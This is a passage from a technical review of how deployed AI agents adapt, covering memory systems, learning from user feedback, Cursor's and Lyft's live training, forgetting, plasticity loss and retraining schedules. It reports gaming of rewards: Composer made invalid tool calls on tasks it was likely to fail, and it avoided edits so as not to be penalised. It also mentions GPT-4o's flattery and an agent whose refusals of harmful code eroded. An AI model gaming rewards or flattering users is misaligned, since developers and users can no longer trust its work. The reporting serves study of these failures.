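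Different tests also reveal whether an agent forgets too much or too little. An agent that reads only recent events will do well after a permanent change, while one that keeps everything may do well if old conditions return. To detect both faults, Run and Ding suggest switching an environment from one set of conditions to another and back. They also suggest running the agent twice after a change, with contexts that are identical except that one includes an impressive but outdated example. The difference in reward measures how much old evidence can mislead the agent.

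### Overwriting a note or keeping its history

Many memory systems keep only the latest version of a fact. Suppose an assistant notes that GitHub's server creates public repositories by default, then replaces the note when version 1.4 starts creating private ones. If the operator goes back to version 1.3, the new note will be wrong and the assistant will no longer have the old one.

EvoMem, which Xu and colleagues tested on EvoArena's chains of changing tasks, adds a history of changes to an agent's existing memory. Whenever an update revises or overwrites a note, EvoMem saves a patch containing the old text, the new text, the time, the reason for the change and the supporting evidence. Facts that replace nothing need no patch. For each task, the agent retrieves its latest notes as usual and the most relevant patches.

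| Domain | Step accuracy without and with EvoMem | Chain accuracy without and with EvoMem |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal | 43.6% → 46.0% | 21.5% → 27.6% |
| Software | 27.9% → 28.3% | 10.0% → 12.1% |
| Preferences | 47.3% → 49.0% | 40.0% → 43.2% |

Step accuracy rose by 1.5 points on average and chain accuracy by nearly 4 points, but some models got worse. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6 each lost more than two points of step accuracy on software, and GLM-5.1 lost 2.9 points on preferences.

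The average gain does not measure the benefit of patches over overwriting, because it includes the terminal agent, which normally has no lasting memory. Its result shows the effect of having some memory rather than none. The preference questions are a better test because the agent there already had a memory system, A-Mem, that revises its own notes. With patches, accuracy rose by 5.2 points on questions about how a preference had developed and by the same amount on questions that combined several preferences, but fell by 0.9 points when the agent had to choose between conflicting preferences. A history of changes can help an agent recover what happened, but the agent still has to decide which preference applies.

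Patches may also protect work that an agent has already done. In the software chains, the share of changes that broke an existing feature fell from 9.1% to 6.3% across three models. But EvoMem also raised scores by 6.5 points on GAIA, a general assistant test whose tasks do not evolve, so some of its benefit probably comes from giving the agent more useful notes of any kind.

### Asking before acting and correcting afterwards

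Even a complete history contains only what the agent has observed. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method, PAHF, that gets the missing information from the user. The agent first searches its memory for relevant preferences. If the request is ambiguous and the memory does not settle it, the agent asks a question and saves the answer. It then acts, and if the user corrects the result, it revises its memory. In one example, the agent asks Kate for her favourite drink and learns that it is Coke. The next day it brings her Coke when she is sleepy, and she explains that she prefers tea when sleepy. Later it brings her tea and learns that she has switched to coffee.

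Liang and colleagues argue that an agent needs both to ask questions before acting and to receive corrections afterwards. Asking helps when the agent knows that it lacks information, but an agent with a clear, outdated note has no reason to ask. Suppose a preference changes once, at a random point in T tasks, and the requests don't reveal when. By task t, the change has happened with probability t/T. Whichever preference the agent assumes, it will be wrong with probability at least the smaller of t/T and 1 − t/T. This averages 1/4 over all the tasks, so without corrections the agent gets at least about a quarter of them wrong on average. If the user corrects the agent's first mistake after each change, the agent makes only one mistake per change.

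Corrections alone are inefficient when requests are ambiguous, because the agent has to make a mistake to learn anything. Let γ be the share of ambiguous tasks. If a well-chosen question has m possible answers, it can reduce the probability of error to 1/m, and k such questions can reduce it to m^(−k). With K changes of preference, an agent that uses both kinds of feedback can expect at most

K + γT m^(−k)

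mistakes. Over 1,000 tasks with five changes, if a fifth of the tasks are ambiguous and each question has four answers, the limit is 55 mistakes with one question per ambiguous task and about 18 with two.

These results assume that users always answer truthfully and that every correction reveals the right action. The argument that corrections are necessary also assumes that the agent never asks when its memory seems clear. An agent that occasionally asked about an old preference could discover a change without being corrected, just as the delivery robot can discover a faster detour by trying it. The agent still needs some source of fresh evidence, either corrections or occasional questions.

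Liang and colleagues tested the method with users simulated by language models. A GPT-4o agent fetched and stored objects for 40 users and shopped for 20 others. It learned each user's preferences, took a test without feedback, learned again after the preferences changed, and took another test. It could ask at most one question per task.

| Agent | Household, before change | Household, after change | Shopping, before change | Shopping, after change |
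|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Only asks first | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Only learns from corrections | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Does both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

After the change, the agent that could only ask questions scored 9 points lower on household tasks than an agent with no memory. It seemed to treat its old notes as enough to handle each request, so it rarely asked again. In shopping, the same kind of agent scored 29 points higher than the one without memory, so a memory that cannot be corrected is not always worse than none.

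After the change, corrections alone worked almost as well as corrections combined with asking first. The gap was 0.5 points in the household tasks, which could be chance, and 3.4 points in shopping. Asking first helped most earlier, when it reduced the agent's mistakes while it was still learning what each user liked.

The simulated users made the changes easy to learn. In one sample conversation, the user tells the agent they have "completely flipped" their preferences and now want coffee. A real user might just get coffee themselves without telling the agent. Liang and colleagues also note that their method has no explicit way to handle mistaken or inconsistent feedback.

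### When is a question worth the interruption?

An agent that asked before every action would follow changes well but would be tiresome to use. If a question always reveals the right action, the agent should ask when

probability of a mistake × cost of a mistake > cost of the interruption.

If a mistake is ten times as costly as an interruption, it should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 10%.

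*DomusMind* (Xu, Wan and Xue) studies this trade-off with a benchmark for smart-home agents, where user preferences and device reliability both drift. The most robust agent overall kept updating a model of the user and asked for confirmation only when it was uncertain. Changing the threshold for asking traded success against annoyance, so an operator can choose a different balance for unlocking a door than for dimming a lamp.

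This approach works only if the agent's uncertainty is realistic. In Liang and colleagues' test, the agent that could only ask questions was confident in its old notes, so an uncertainty threshold would not have made it ask. Asking about preferences also cannot reveal a faulty device. In DomusMind, agents with perfect access to the user's preferences still could not overcome tool drift. If a light switch has become unreliable, the agent needs to check whether the light came on.

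### Recording what supports a belief

An agent could judge its notes better if they included the reasons for believing them. *HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores each belief about a user as a claim with its evidence, scope and status. The scope might show that an order for oat milk applied only to a single delivery, and the status might show that the user has withdrawn a preference for spicy food. HabitusMem does not give beliefs numerical probabilities, so the agent has to judge from the cited evidence whether a claim rests on repeated statements or a single purchase.

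A separate language model writes these records. It reads the interaction history and the current request, then selects the beliefs that matter for that request. It starts again from the original history whenever the request or history changes, so mistakes in one summary do not carry over into the next, as they can when a model repeatedly summarizes its own summaries. The agent that uses the memory adapts without special training, but Lu and colleagues did train the model that writes it.

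The memory system HabitusMem was tested with two agents, Qwen3.5-397B and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On 5,000 questions about users' preferences, Qwen answered 53.7% correctly with HabitusMem, 48.9% with the best of five other memory systems, and 56.9% with the full history. The agents were also tested on VitaBench 2.0, which has 771 tasks such as ordering deliveries and booking travel. DeepSeek's average score was higher with HabitusMem than with the full history (0.357 against 0.312), while Qwen's was slightly lower (0.329 against 0.338). Both agents were unreliable, succeeding in all four attempts on only about 13% of the tasks.

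Most of the gain on the preference questions came from choosing beliefs for the current request. Without the request, the writer's notes gave Qwen an accuracy of only about 40%. When Lu and colleagues retrained the writer to leave out evidence, scope and status, accuracy fell by only 1.3 points for Qwen and 1.9 for DeepSeek. On VitaBench, Qwen succeeded in all four attempts on 17.3% of tasks without these fields and 13.1% with them. Recording the support for a belief is sensible, but these experiments provide little evidence that agents make good use of that information.

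Better knowledge of the user would not fix most failures on VitaBench. Even with a profile of the user's true preferences, Qwen averaged 0.333 and DeepSeek 0.384. As in DomusMind, an agent can have accurate information about a user's preferences and still fail to satisfy them.

### What context cannot supply

An agent's context can only contain evidence that has been collected, and frozen language models are often poor at collecting it. In several studies that Run and Ding review, models needed explicit summaries of past results or help from a separate algorithm to explore reliably. This is consistent with the results from AdaExploreBench, where many models chose uninformative probes.

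Agents can perform much better if they explore their environment before starting work. In a test-time adaptation study presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, agents first explored how their environment responded to actions. Their success rate on the multi-site tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, rose from 2% to 23%. WebArena's tasks do not change over time, so this result shows that agents can learn about an unfamiliar environment but doesn't show whether they can adapt when it changes. If a website were redesigned, what they had learned could become outdated, and they would have to notice the redesign and explore again.

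Context also cannot supply every ability that training left out. In the Bayesian formula, a task that starts with zero probability stays at zero however much evidence arrives. A language model has no explicit list of tasks, but it can use a note only if training taught it to act on that kind of information. For example, a note about a tool's new option is enough if the model can already use similar options. If a robot's joint has become stiff, though, a note saying so may not be enough for the model to produce the precise movements the joint now needs.

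Nobody knows how well this kind of adaptation works over very long histories. Run and Ding find no theory that predicts how an agent's losses depend on the length of its context, the share of stale evidence in it and errors in retrieval. They also consider exploration under changing feedback only partly studied. When a familiar action starts to earn less, the agent may need different experiments to tell whether the dynamics or the reward changed.

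To find out why an agent fails to adapt, researchers can remove everything that predates the change from its context. If the agent then does well, it needs better ways to detect changes and select evidence. If it still fails with enough current and correct evidence, a better memory is unlikely to help. GPT-6 Astra showed signs of the second problem in HorizonBench, where it often chose the wrong reply even when the user had stated the new preference.

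## Can an agent adapt by continuing to train after deployment?

Further training changes an agent's weights, so it can teach skills that a note in the context may not, such as new ways for a robot to move with a stiff joint. In online reinforcement learning, developers keep updating a policy using the rewards it receives in real use. But each update can also damage old skills, and a network that trains for long enough can become worse at learning.

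### One cycle of online training

The makers of the code editor Cursor, now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), continue to train two of its models after deployment. One of these models, Composer, is an agent that edits files and runs commands at a programmer's request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a training cycle that takes about five hours.

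Cursor records how programmers respond to the work of its current model, collecting billions of tokens of these interactions, and converts them into rewards. It then updates all of the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. The new version could still be worse in unexpected ways, so Cursor runs it on a set of coding tests. If the scores have not dropped significantly, Cursor releases the new version and repeats the process.

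Cursor first used live training on Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit and displays it as a suggestion. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer will accept a suggestion with probability p, showing it earns an average of

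0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to show nothing when its best guess is probably wrong. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's length and on whether it jumps to another part of the code.

To increase the average reward J, Cursor uses a policy-gradient method. The gradient ∇J is the direction in which to change the weights θ so that J rises fastest, and it equals

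∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ ln π_θ(a | s) ].

Each recorded action contributes to the update of the agent's weights. Its contribution is the change in weights that would make the action more likely, multiplied by the action's reward. A rejected suggestion has a negative reward, so its contribution makes that suggestion less likely.

The formula holds only if the actions came from the current policy. Suppose the old version of Tab suggested completion A nine times out of ten in some situation and completion B once, and an update makes the two equally likely. In data from the old version, A still counts nine times as much as B, when they should now count equally. Developers can correct for this by weighting each B by 0.5/0.1 = 5 and each A by 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. But then a tenth of the data carries half the weight, which makes the estimate noisy. No correction can help with a completion that the old version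 never suggested. Cursor therefore releases each new version to users and collects fresh data from it, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

### What Cursor gained from live training

The Tab model trained in this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of opportunities to make a suggestion stayed the same, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The higher acceptance rate came almost entirely from leaving out suggestions that they would have rejected.

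Behdin and colleagues cite these figures as a benefit of agents that never stop learning. But the new reward penalised unwanted suggestions, so the model would have improved even if programmers' habits and code had not changed. A copy frozen on the new model's release day would have had the same advantage over the previous model that day. Cursor could measure the value of continued training by giving some users a frozen copy and checking whether the updated model's lead over it grows each week. Neither of Cursor's accounts reports such a comparison.

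Cursor says it trains Composer on real users because simulated programmers behave differently from real ones, although a computer is fairly easy to simulate. In a comparison of Composer 1.5 versions on real users, this live training increased the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These modest gains also seem to come from more relevant data. Live training could help the agent adapt when users' habits or a software library change, but the published results do not measure how well it does so.

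Live training also let Composer exploit errors in the reward. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because those tasks then earned no negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting the invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it did not write. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

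Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to hide in live training than in simulation, because real users complain when their work doesn't get done. Those complaints are a good defence against an agent that avoids work, but a weaker one against an agent that pleases users without helping them. The flattering version of GPT-4o, for example, did well in OpenAI's trial.

### How Lyft updates the value of a driver

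Every few seconds, Lyft gathers the waiting riders and available drivers in an area and chooses the set of matches with the highest total score. Until 2021, these scores did not take account of where a trip would leave the driver. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe a replacement that estimates V(s), the amount an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few hours. The score of a trip is

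r + (1 − p)(γ^d V(s′) − V(s)),

where r is the expected fare, p the probability of cancellation, d the length of the trip, and s′ the place and time at which it ends.

Suppose a driver in Oakland at 7 a.m. can expect to earn $225. A $45 trip to San Francisco would leave the driver where they can expect to earn another $210, so the trip's score, ignoring cancellations and discounting, is 45 + 210 − 225 = $30. A $50 trip to a quiet suburb, where the driver can expect to earn another $160, scores −$15 despite the higher fare.

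After each match, Lyft updates the value of the starting point:

V(s) ← V(s) + α( r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s) ).

If α is 0.1, the trip to San Francisco raises Oakland's value from $225 to $228. Idle drivers lower the value of the place where they are waiting. The update works like the running estimate in the bandit examples, but uses the fare plus the destination's value instead of a single reward, so recent trips gradually replace old ones in the estimate.

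The estimates do follow changes. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when demand rose and drivers were scarce, the value of a driver climbed well above the previous week's level, then returned to it a few days later. New Year's Eve is predictable, so a frozen policy that accounted for the date might have handled it too. A live estimate is more useful for an unexpected event, such as the pandemic that led Lyft to start the project.

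Each of Lyft's estimates is a weighted sum of numbers for the zone, the time, the type of vehicle and some combinations of these. Azagirre and colleagues did not use a neural network because they considered neural networks too opaque to update in real time in such a critical part of the business.

### Testing Lyft's method by switching it on and off

Lyft tested the method with switchback experiments, in which a whole region alternates between the new method and the old one. In a simple version, a random draw decides which method runs in the first hour, the other runs in the next, and the order is reversed the following week. Lyft could not test the method by giving it to half of its riders, because both halves would share the same drivers. If the new method moved drivers to better places, riders matched by the old one would benefit too, and the difference between the groups would be misleading.

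After a switch, drivers take time to spread out differently, and most measures needed two to three hours to settle. Lyft therefore needed periods of more than four hours and discarded the data around each switch. Longer periods meant fewer of them in a week, so the tests had to run longer.

With the new method, the share of requests for which Lyft could find no driver fell by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often and gave 1% more five-star ratings. Lyft estimated that the extra rides would bring in more than $30 million a year and introduced the method everywhere in 2021.

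This is strong evidence that the new method was better than the old one, but the experiment changed two things at once. Lyft added the driver's future earnings to the scores, which the old method had left out entirely, and began updating the scores in real time. Comparing the live values with a frozen copy of them would have separated the two effects.

Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* describes a neural network that also estimates drivers' future earnings, but Uber retrains it only once a week. In switchback experiments, it raised drivers' earnings by 0.52% and reduced riders' cancellations by 2.2%, slightly less than Lyft's 3% reduction. The two companies have different markets and started from different algorithms, so this difference does not measure the value of real-time updates. Still, Uber's result suggests that estimating future earnings brings a good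 part of the benefit even when the estimates are several days old.

In the days between updates, Uber also checks the network's predictions against drivers' actual earnings in real time. The matching system automatically relies less on the predictions when they become inaccurate.

### Why new training can erase old skills

Catastrophic forgetting is a sharp drop in a network's performance on earlier tasks after it trains on later ones. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes it as a persistent problem when developers adapt a language model to one field after another.

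A model with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose the delivery robot predicts the value of a corridor trip by adding a weight for the corridor to a second weight that applies only in the morning. Both weights are 1, so it correctly predicts 2 for a morning trip. The robot then moves to the afternoon shift, where a corridor trip is worth 3. Afternoon predictions don't use the morning weight, so training doesn't change it and raises the corridor weight to 3. If the robot returns to the morning shift, it will predict 3 + 1 = 4 for a trip that is still worth 2.

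The model could have represented both facts. With a corridor weight of 3 and a morning weight of −1, it would have predicted 3 in the afternoon and 2 in the morning. Training did not produce these weights because errors about mornings carried no penalty in the afternoon data.

The usual remedies add such a penalty. Replay mixes some old examples into the new training data. Here, training on both kinds of trip would lead the model to the weights 3 and −1. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. It would hold the corridor weight somewhere between 1 and 3, so the model would partly forget mornings and only partly learn afternoons. Distillation trains the new model to give the same answers as the old one on selected inputs, which preserves the prediction of 2 for mornings without a record of what those trips earned.

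All three assume that the old behaviour is worth keeping. If morning trips had also changed, replaying old ones would teach the model something false, just as old votes mislead a reward model when preferences have changed. Live training has the opposite weakness. It can forget a skill that users may still need, because it treats a skill they have not needed lately like one that is out of date. The tests before each release are a partial defence against forgetting, since they can detect the loss of a skill only if somebody included it.

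### Why a network can lose the ability to learn

A network that keeps training can also lose plasticity, which means it becomes slower to learn anything new. This differs from forgetting a task, which the network can often learn again. One possible cause is dormant units, which give almost the same output for any input and so receive almost no training signal. Another is that the weights grow, because an update of a given size changes a large weight by a smaller proportion than a small one.

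In the best-known experiments, published in *Nature* in 2024, Dohare and colleagues trained networks on long series of image-classification tasks and on reinforcement-learning problems. Networks trained with standard methods gradually lost plasticity until they learned no better than shallow ones. The proposed remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small share of the least-used units to random values. These units can then learn again, and resetting them erases little of what the network has learned because it was hardly using them.

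Those networks were small by the standards of language models. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) looked for the same effect in models with 5 million to 314 million parameters, not counting those that represent individual tokens. Each model trained on English, Chinese, French, Japanese, Spanish, German, Portuguese and Russian in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each, then repeated the cycle with new text. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on 5 billion tokens of Vietnamese and recorded how quickly its errors fell. They then discarded the copy, so Vietnamese was still new to the model at the next test.

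All the models eventually became slower to learn Vietnamese. The decline began after the first cycle for the models with 5 million and 12 million parameters, but only after the seventh for the one with 83 million. Larger models also benefited more at first from training on other languages, and the largest improved by more than 1.5% before it began to decline. The researchers reset the optimiser, the part of the training program that stores information about recent updates, at the start of each language, so the cause must lie in the weights.

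Larger models declined later, but they still declined, and the delay grew more slowly than model size. For the 83-million-parameter model, seven cycles are 280 billion tokens. If the trend continued, a model 100 times as large would begin to decline before it had trained on 28 trillion tokens. Nobody has tested this trend above 314 million parameters, and the changes measured so far are a few per cent or less, so the trend is not yet a reason to avoid updating a large model. Training from users' rewards may also affect plasticity differently from training on text.

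Short sequences of updates seem to do little damage. In *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026), a language model with 500 million parameters trained on mathematics problems, then short programs, then general questions, with 20 passes through each set. The model lost a little plasticity, which made the later tasks slightly harder to learn. An experiment with three tasks can't show a decline that appears only after hundreds, but it may be a fair guide for a company that fine-tunes its agent a few times a year.

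Researchers also disagree about how much the abruptness of a change matters. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) points out that most experiments switch suddenly between tasks, while the real world often changes slowly. Making the transitions gradual reduced the loss of plasticity. But Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues also found it in models trained on a constant mixture of languages. Gradual change may slow the loss, but long training can apparently cause it even when nothing changes. Hernandez-Garcia's team measured dormant units and growing weights, among other things, but did not find a single cause that developers could monitor or correct.

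### How much to update, and how often

Developers can train a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, while leaving the original weights fixed. In a common type, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the model uses W + BA in place of a weight matrix W, and developers train only B and A. For example, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. A 4,096 × 8 matrix B and an 8 × 4,096 matrix A contain 65,536 in total, about 0.4% as many.

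This saves a lot of memory. For each weight it trains, a standard optimiser needs the gradient and two other stored numbers. A full update of a model with 10 billion weights therefore needs room for 30 billion extra numbers, while adapters of this size throughout the model would need about 120 million. The saving in computation is smaller because every training example still has to pass through the whole model.

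An adapter can still cause forgetting while it is active. In the two-weight example, it would add 2 to the corridor weight, and the prediction for mornings would again be 4. But switching it off restores the original prediction of 2. A company could also keep one adapter for each set of conditions, which would suit changes that recur, but something would have to select the right one. A small adapter also limits how much the model can change, so it may not be enough for the model to learn a skill very different from those it already has.

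| What the developer updates | Example | How soon feedback has an effect | Main cost | What it overwrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A table of estimates | Lyft's driver values | Seconds | A very large number of small updates | Earlier estimates for similar places and times |
| All the weights, starting from the current ones | Composer | About five hours | Training, testing and releasing a whole model each time | Potentially any existing skill |
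| An adapter | A version of an agent for one company | Similar to a full update, if it needs the same feedback and tests | Much less memory, but as much testing | Nothing permanently |
| All the weights, starting afresh | Uber's driver values | Up to a week | Learning everything again | The whole previous policy |

Retraining from scratch avoids a gradual loss of plasticity, because each new network starts with its full ability to learn. It also makes the choice of data explicit, since the new policy learns only from the data selected for training. Uber can afford to do this every week with the network it uses to value drivers, but retraining a large language model from scratch would cost far more.

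The environment keeps changing while an agent trains, so the agent must balance how often it observes the environment against how long it trains between observations. *Tempo Adaptation in Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Ding and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that has ten seconds to learn to reach a moving box, where each policy update takes one second. If the robot observes the box ten times, it can predict the box's position well but has time for only one update between observations. With four observations, it can make three updates each time, so its policy is better trained but relies on a less accurate prediction. The paper's method sets the training time according to how fast the environment changes. It earned more reward than four standard methods on three simulated robot tasks.

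A simple calculation gives a rough idea of the best interval. Suppose a service collects feedback for τ hours, trains on it, and uses the result for the next τ hours. Over that time, its evidence is τ hours old on average. If each hour of age costs v points per hour of service, and each release costs c points in computing and testing, the total cost per hour is

vτ + c/τ,

which is lowest when τ = √(c/v). With c = 100 and v = 4, the best interval is five hours. If the world changed four times as fast, it would be two and a half.

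The calculation leaves out noise, which sets a lower limit on the interval. Cursor needs large batches of interactions to see any progress, and a service with a thousandth of its users would take months to collect as much feedback as Composer gets in five hours. Feedback can also be slow to arrive. Most Composer users respond within an hour, but Cursor expects future agents to work on longer tasks and get feedback only every few hours or less often. An agent managing a three-month project could not learn from the outcome until the project ended.

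### Robots that wear out or leave the simulator

Developers often train a robot's policy in simulation, where practice is inexpensive and falls do no damage. The policy often fails when transferred to a physical robot. According to Behdin and colleagues, friction, mass and inertia are difficult to model exactly, real camera images differ from simulated ones, and the delay between sensors and motors differs from the delay in simulation. Wear then changes the robot further, as friction did in the Rusting Pendulum.

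The usual remedies are applied before deployment. Domain randomisation trains the policy in many simulations with different friction, mass and lighting, in the hope that the real robot will fall within the simulated range. It can also prepare the robot for some wear if that range includes stiff joints. System identification measures the real robot and adjusts the simulator to match it. The adjusted simulator matches the robot as it was when measured, so somebody would have to repeat the measurements as the robot aged.

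Training on the physical robot avoids these modelling errors, but collecting the data takes a long time. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2019 study of real-world grasping in which better use of simulation reduced the number of real samples needed from 580,000 to 5,000. If each grasp took ten seconds, that would cut continuous practice from 67 days to 14 hours. The study covered training a robot before use, so it does not show how much practice a robot would need to adapt to a worn gripper. Fourteen hours would be acceptable for a part that wears out over a year, but far too long for a joint that fails in the middle of a task, when the robot would need a quick diagnosis and a safe fallback.

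A deployed robot also has to measure its own success. Lyft records every fare and Cursor records every accepted suggestion, so both get rewards from normal use of their services. A delivery robot can detect when it has reached an office, but it can't detect that glass in the parcel is broken unless it has a suitable sensor or the recipient reports the damage. Without this information, further training could make the robot faster and rougher while increasing its measured reward.

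## Should deployed agents keep learning, or be frozen and retrained?

Further training helps only if the reward an agent can measure reflects what people want. Behdin and colleagues build this condition into their case that deployed agents should never stop learning. They call a deployment "measurable" if the agent has limited capacity or resources but still receives a usable reward. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

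1. The world is more complex than the agent can represent, or than it can learn with the time and computing power available.
2. No policy within the agent's reach is therefore the best one in every situation it will meet.
3. After deployment, a reward still shows the agent how well it is doing.
4. The best agents therefore keep using this reward to change their policies, and developers should deploy agents that do so.

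The first premise can hold even in an environment that never changes. Suppose a corridor trip is always worth 2 points in the morning and 3 in the afternoon, but the delivery robot has no clock and can store only one value for the trip. A fixed value of 2.5 is always wrong by 0.5, while a value that keeps adjusting is nearly right for most of each shift. Behdin and colleagues cite a 2007 paper by Sutton, Koop and Silver that found this kind of advantage in an unchanging environment.

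### What it means never to stop learning

The idea of an agent that never stops learning comes from Abel and colleagues, whose definition starts with a set of basic policies, such as every possible setting of the weights in a particular neural network. A learning rule picks a policy from the set based on the history of actions and observations so far, and the agent follows it. The agent has stopped learning if, from some point on, it behaves like a single policy in the set. An agent that can never reach such a point is a continual learner. A problem counts as continual reinforcement learning if all the best agents for it are continual learners.

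Whether the best robot is a continual learner depends on which policies are in the set. Suppose builders come and go in the robot's corridor for years, and a notice at the entrance shows when they are there. If the set contains only "always take the corridor" and "always take the detour", the best robot switches between the two forever, so it is a continual learner. If the set also contains "take the detour when the notice is up", the same robot making the same trips follows one fixed policy, so it no longer counts as one. Abel and colleagues prove that, outside a special case, any continual problem stops being continual under some other set of policies. They argue that the choice of set isn't arbitrary in practice, because hardware and network design limit which policies a developer can use.

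Whether a frozen language model with a growing memory is still learning depends on how the set is chosen. It is still learning if each member of the set is the model's behaviour with one particular memory. If each member is instead one setting of the weights, with access to the whole history, the agent stopped learning when its developer froze the weights.

A system in which a company retrains its agent every week indefinitely also never settles on one policy. Behdin and colleagues accept that such retraining can count as continual learning, so the definition doesn't show that an agent should update after every interaction instead of once a week. The definition also ranks agents only by a chosen measure of performance. Unless that measure subtracts the costs of computing, testing and accidents, the highest-ranked agent may be one that no company should run.

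In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) argue that MDPs, optimal policies and expected total reward are poor foundations for agents that learn forever, and propose replacements.

### Is scheduled retraining good enough?

Behdin and colleagues object to retraining mainly because people outside the agent decide when and how to do it. An agent might choose a better time or a better change than its engineers would, especially where people know little, as in exploring other planets. Still, they advise companies to ask whether periodic retraining is costly, slow or insufficient before investing in continual learning. If it is none of these, then by their test the company need not change.

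*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared the options in 3,933 runs. In each run, a simple classifier labelled a stream of 10,000 or 50,000 examples, and the correct labels began to change halfway through. The classifier could retrain at most 5, 10 or 20 times, and the old version stayed in use while each new one was being prepared. The table gives accuracy after the change.

| Task | Never updated | Retrained on a schedule | Updated after every example |
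|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 50.5% | 65.8% | 77.4% |
| Detecting network intrusions | 28.7% | 84.4% | 96.0% |
| Predicting loan defaults | 48.9% | 70.4% | 71.5% |

Constant updating won by more than 11 points on two tasks and by about one point on the third. The setup favoured it, because the classifier received the right answer immediately after every prediction, whereas a real lender may wait months or years to learn that a borrower has defaulted. The classifier was also linear, so small updates needed little compute and took effect quickly, and its predictions did not affect later examples. A language-model agent has none of these advantages. Scheduled retraining would probably also have done better with more than 20 retrainings.

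Dasari also tested classifiers that retrained when an alarm went off. After an abrupt change in the artificial data, retraining on a schedule reached 70.3%, compared with about 61% to 62% for two kinds of alarm. One alarm used up most of its retraining budget on noise before anything had changed, and the other often missed gradual changes. The alarms did slightly better than the schedule only when conditions switched back and forth, and that difference could be due to chance. So an agent that decides when to update won't necessarily do better than one that updates on a fixed schedule, at least with triggers this simple.

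*When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) points out that the right schedule also depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future. The risk that a release does damage matters too. In the earlier calculation of how often to release updates, the average age of a service's evidence equalled the interval between releases. The service lost 4 points per hour for each hour of that average age, and 100 points for each release, so the best interval was √(100/4) = 5 hours. If one release in a thousand does a million points of damage, the service loses another 1,000 points per release on average, and the best interval grows to √(1,100/4), or nearly 17 hours. This assumes that small updates are as risky as large ones, which may not be true.

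### Context instead of training, and rewards that mislead

Another objection is that a broadly trained model may already know enough to handle new situations using details from its context. Behdin and colleagues answer that broad training gives an agent a good start but can't cover everything it will meet in a long deployment. They accept that learning from context could count as continual learning, but leave open whether a limited context allows enough exploration and lets an agent work out which actions led to a reward. This narrows the disagreement, since both sides can agree that an agent should adapt and still disagree about whether the changes belong in its weights.

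The premise about rewards is harder to defend. A robot vacuum cleaner can have many sensors around it in the factory, but in a home it gets only occasional feedback. A worn sensor can also give false readings, and the agent will learn from them. Behdin and colleagues respond by limiting their claim to deployments where the reward exists and can be trusted. They add that many companies have reliable feedback, such as click-through rates, revenue and accepted suggestions, and still freeze their policies.

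But an accurate click-through rate can still be a poor measure of what users want. A recommender can raise it by changing people's tastes, and users' ratings helped produce the flattering version of GPT-4o. So for assistants whose users can't easily judge the results, the argument applies to fewer deployments than the amount of feedback suggests. It is more convincing for Lyft, where a completed trip and its fare are close to what the company wants to measure.

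### Is a tested, frozen policy safer?

Developers can test a frozen policy at length before release, and the results will still describe the same policy a year later, whereas an agent that keeps learning may have changed by the time anyone reads its test results. Behdin and colleagues argue that freezing isn't safe either, because as the world changes, a frozen policy either degrades or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. They also suggest that an agent that keeps learning could adapt to new safety rules without being retrained from scratch.

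Dasari's intrusion detector shows the danger of freezing. After the change, the frozen version labelled only 28.7% of network traffic correctly, while a coin toss would have got about half right. Dasari created some of the change artificially, so a real detector might decline less. Still, an operator who relied on tests from before the change would have badly overestimated how well the network was protected.

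This is a good argument against freezing a policy permanently, but a weaker one against retraining, testing and freezing it again, which also responds to change. New safety rules aren't a reason for constant updating either, because someone has to turn their text into rewards or instructions before an agent can learn from them.

### How ordinary experience can erode safety

Updating an agent can make it less safe even if nobody attacks it. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software repairs and save the strategies it found, without changing its weights. The agent refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code before the repairs, but only 54.4% with the saved strategies in its context. The share of harmful requests it carried out rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The researchers also tested models whose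 weights had been updated by training on tasks the models had generated themselves, and all of these became less safe.

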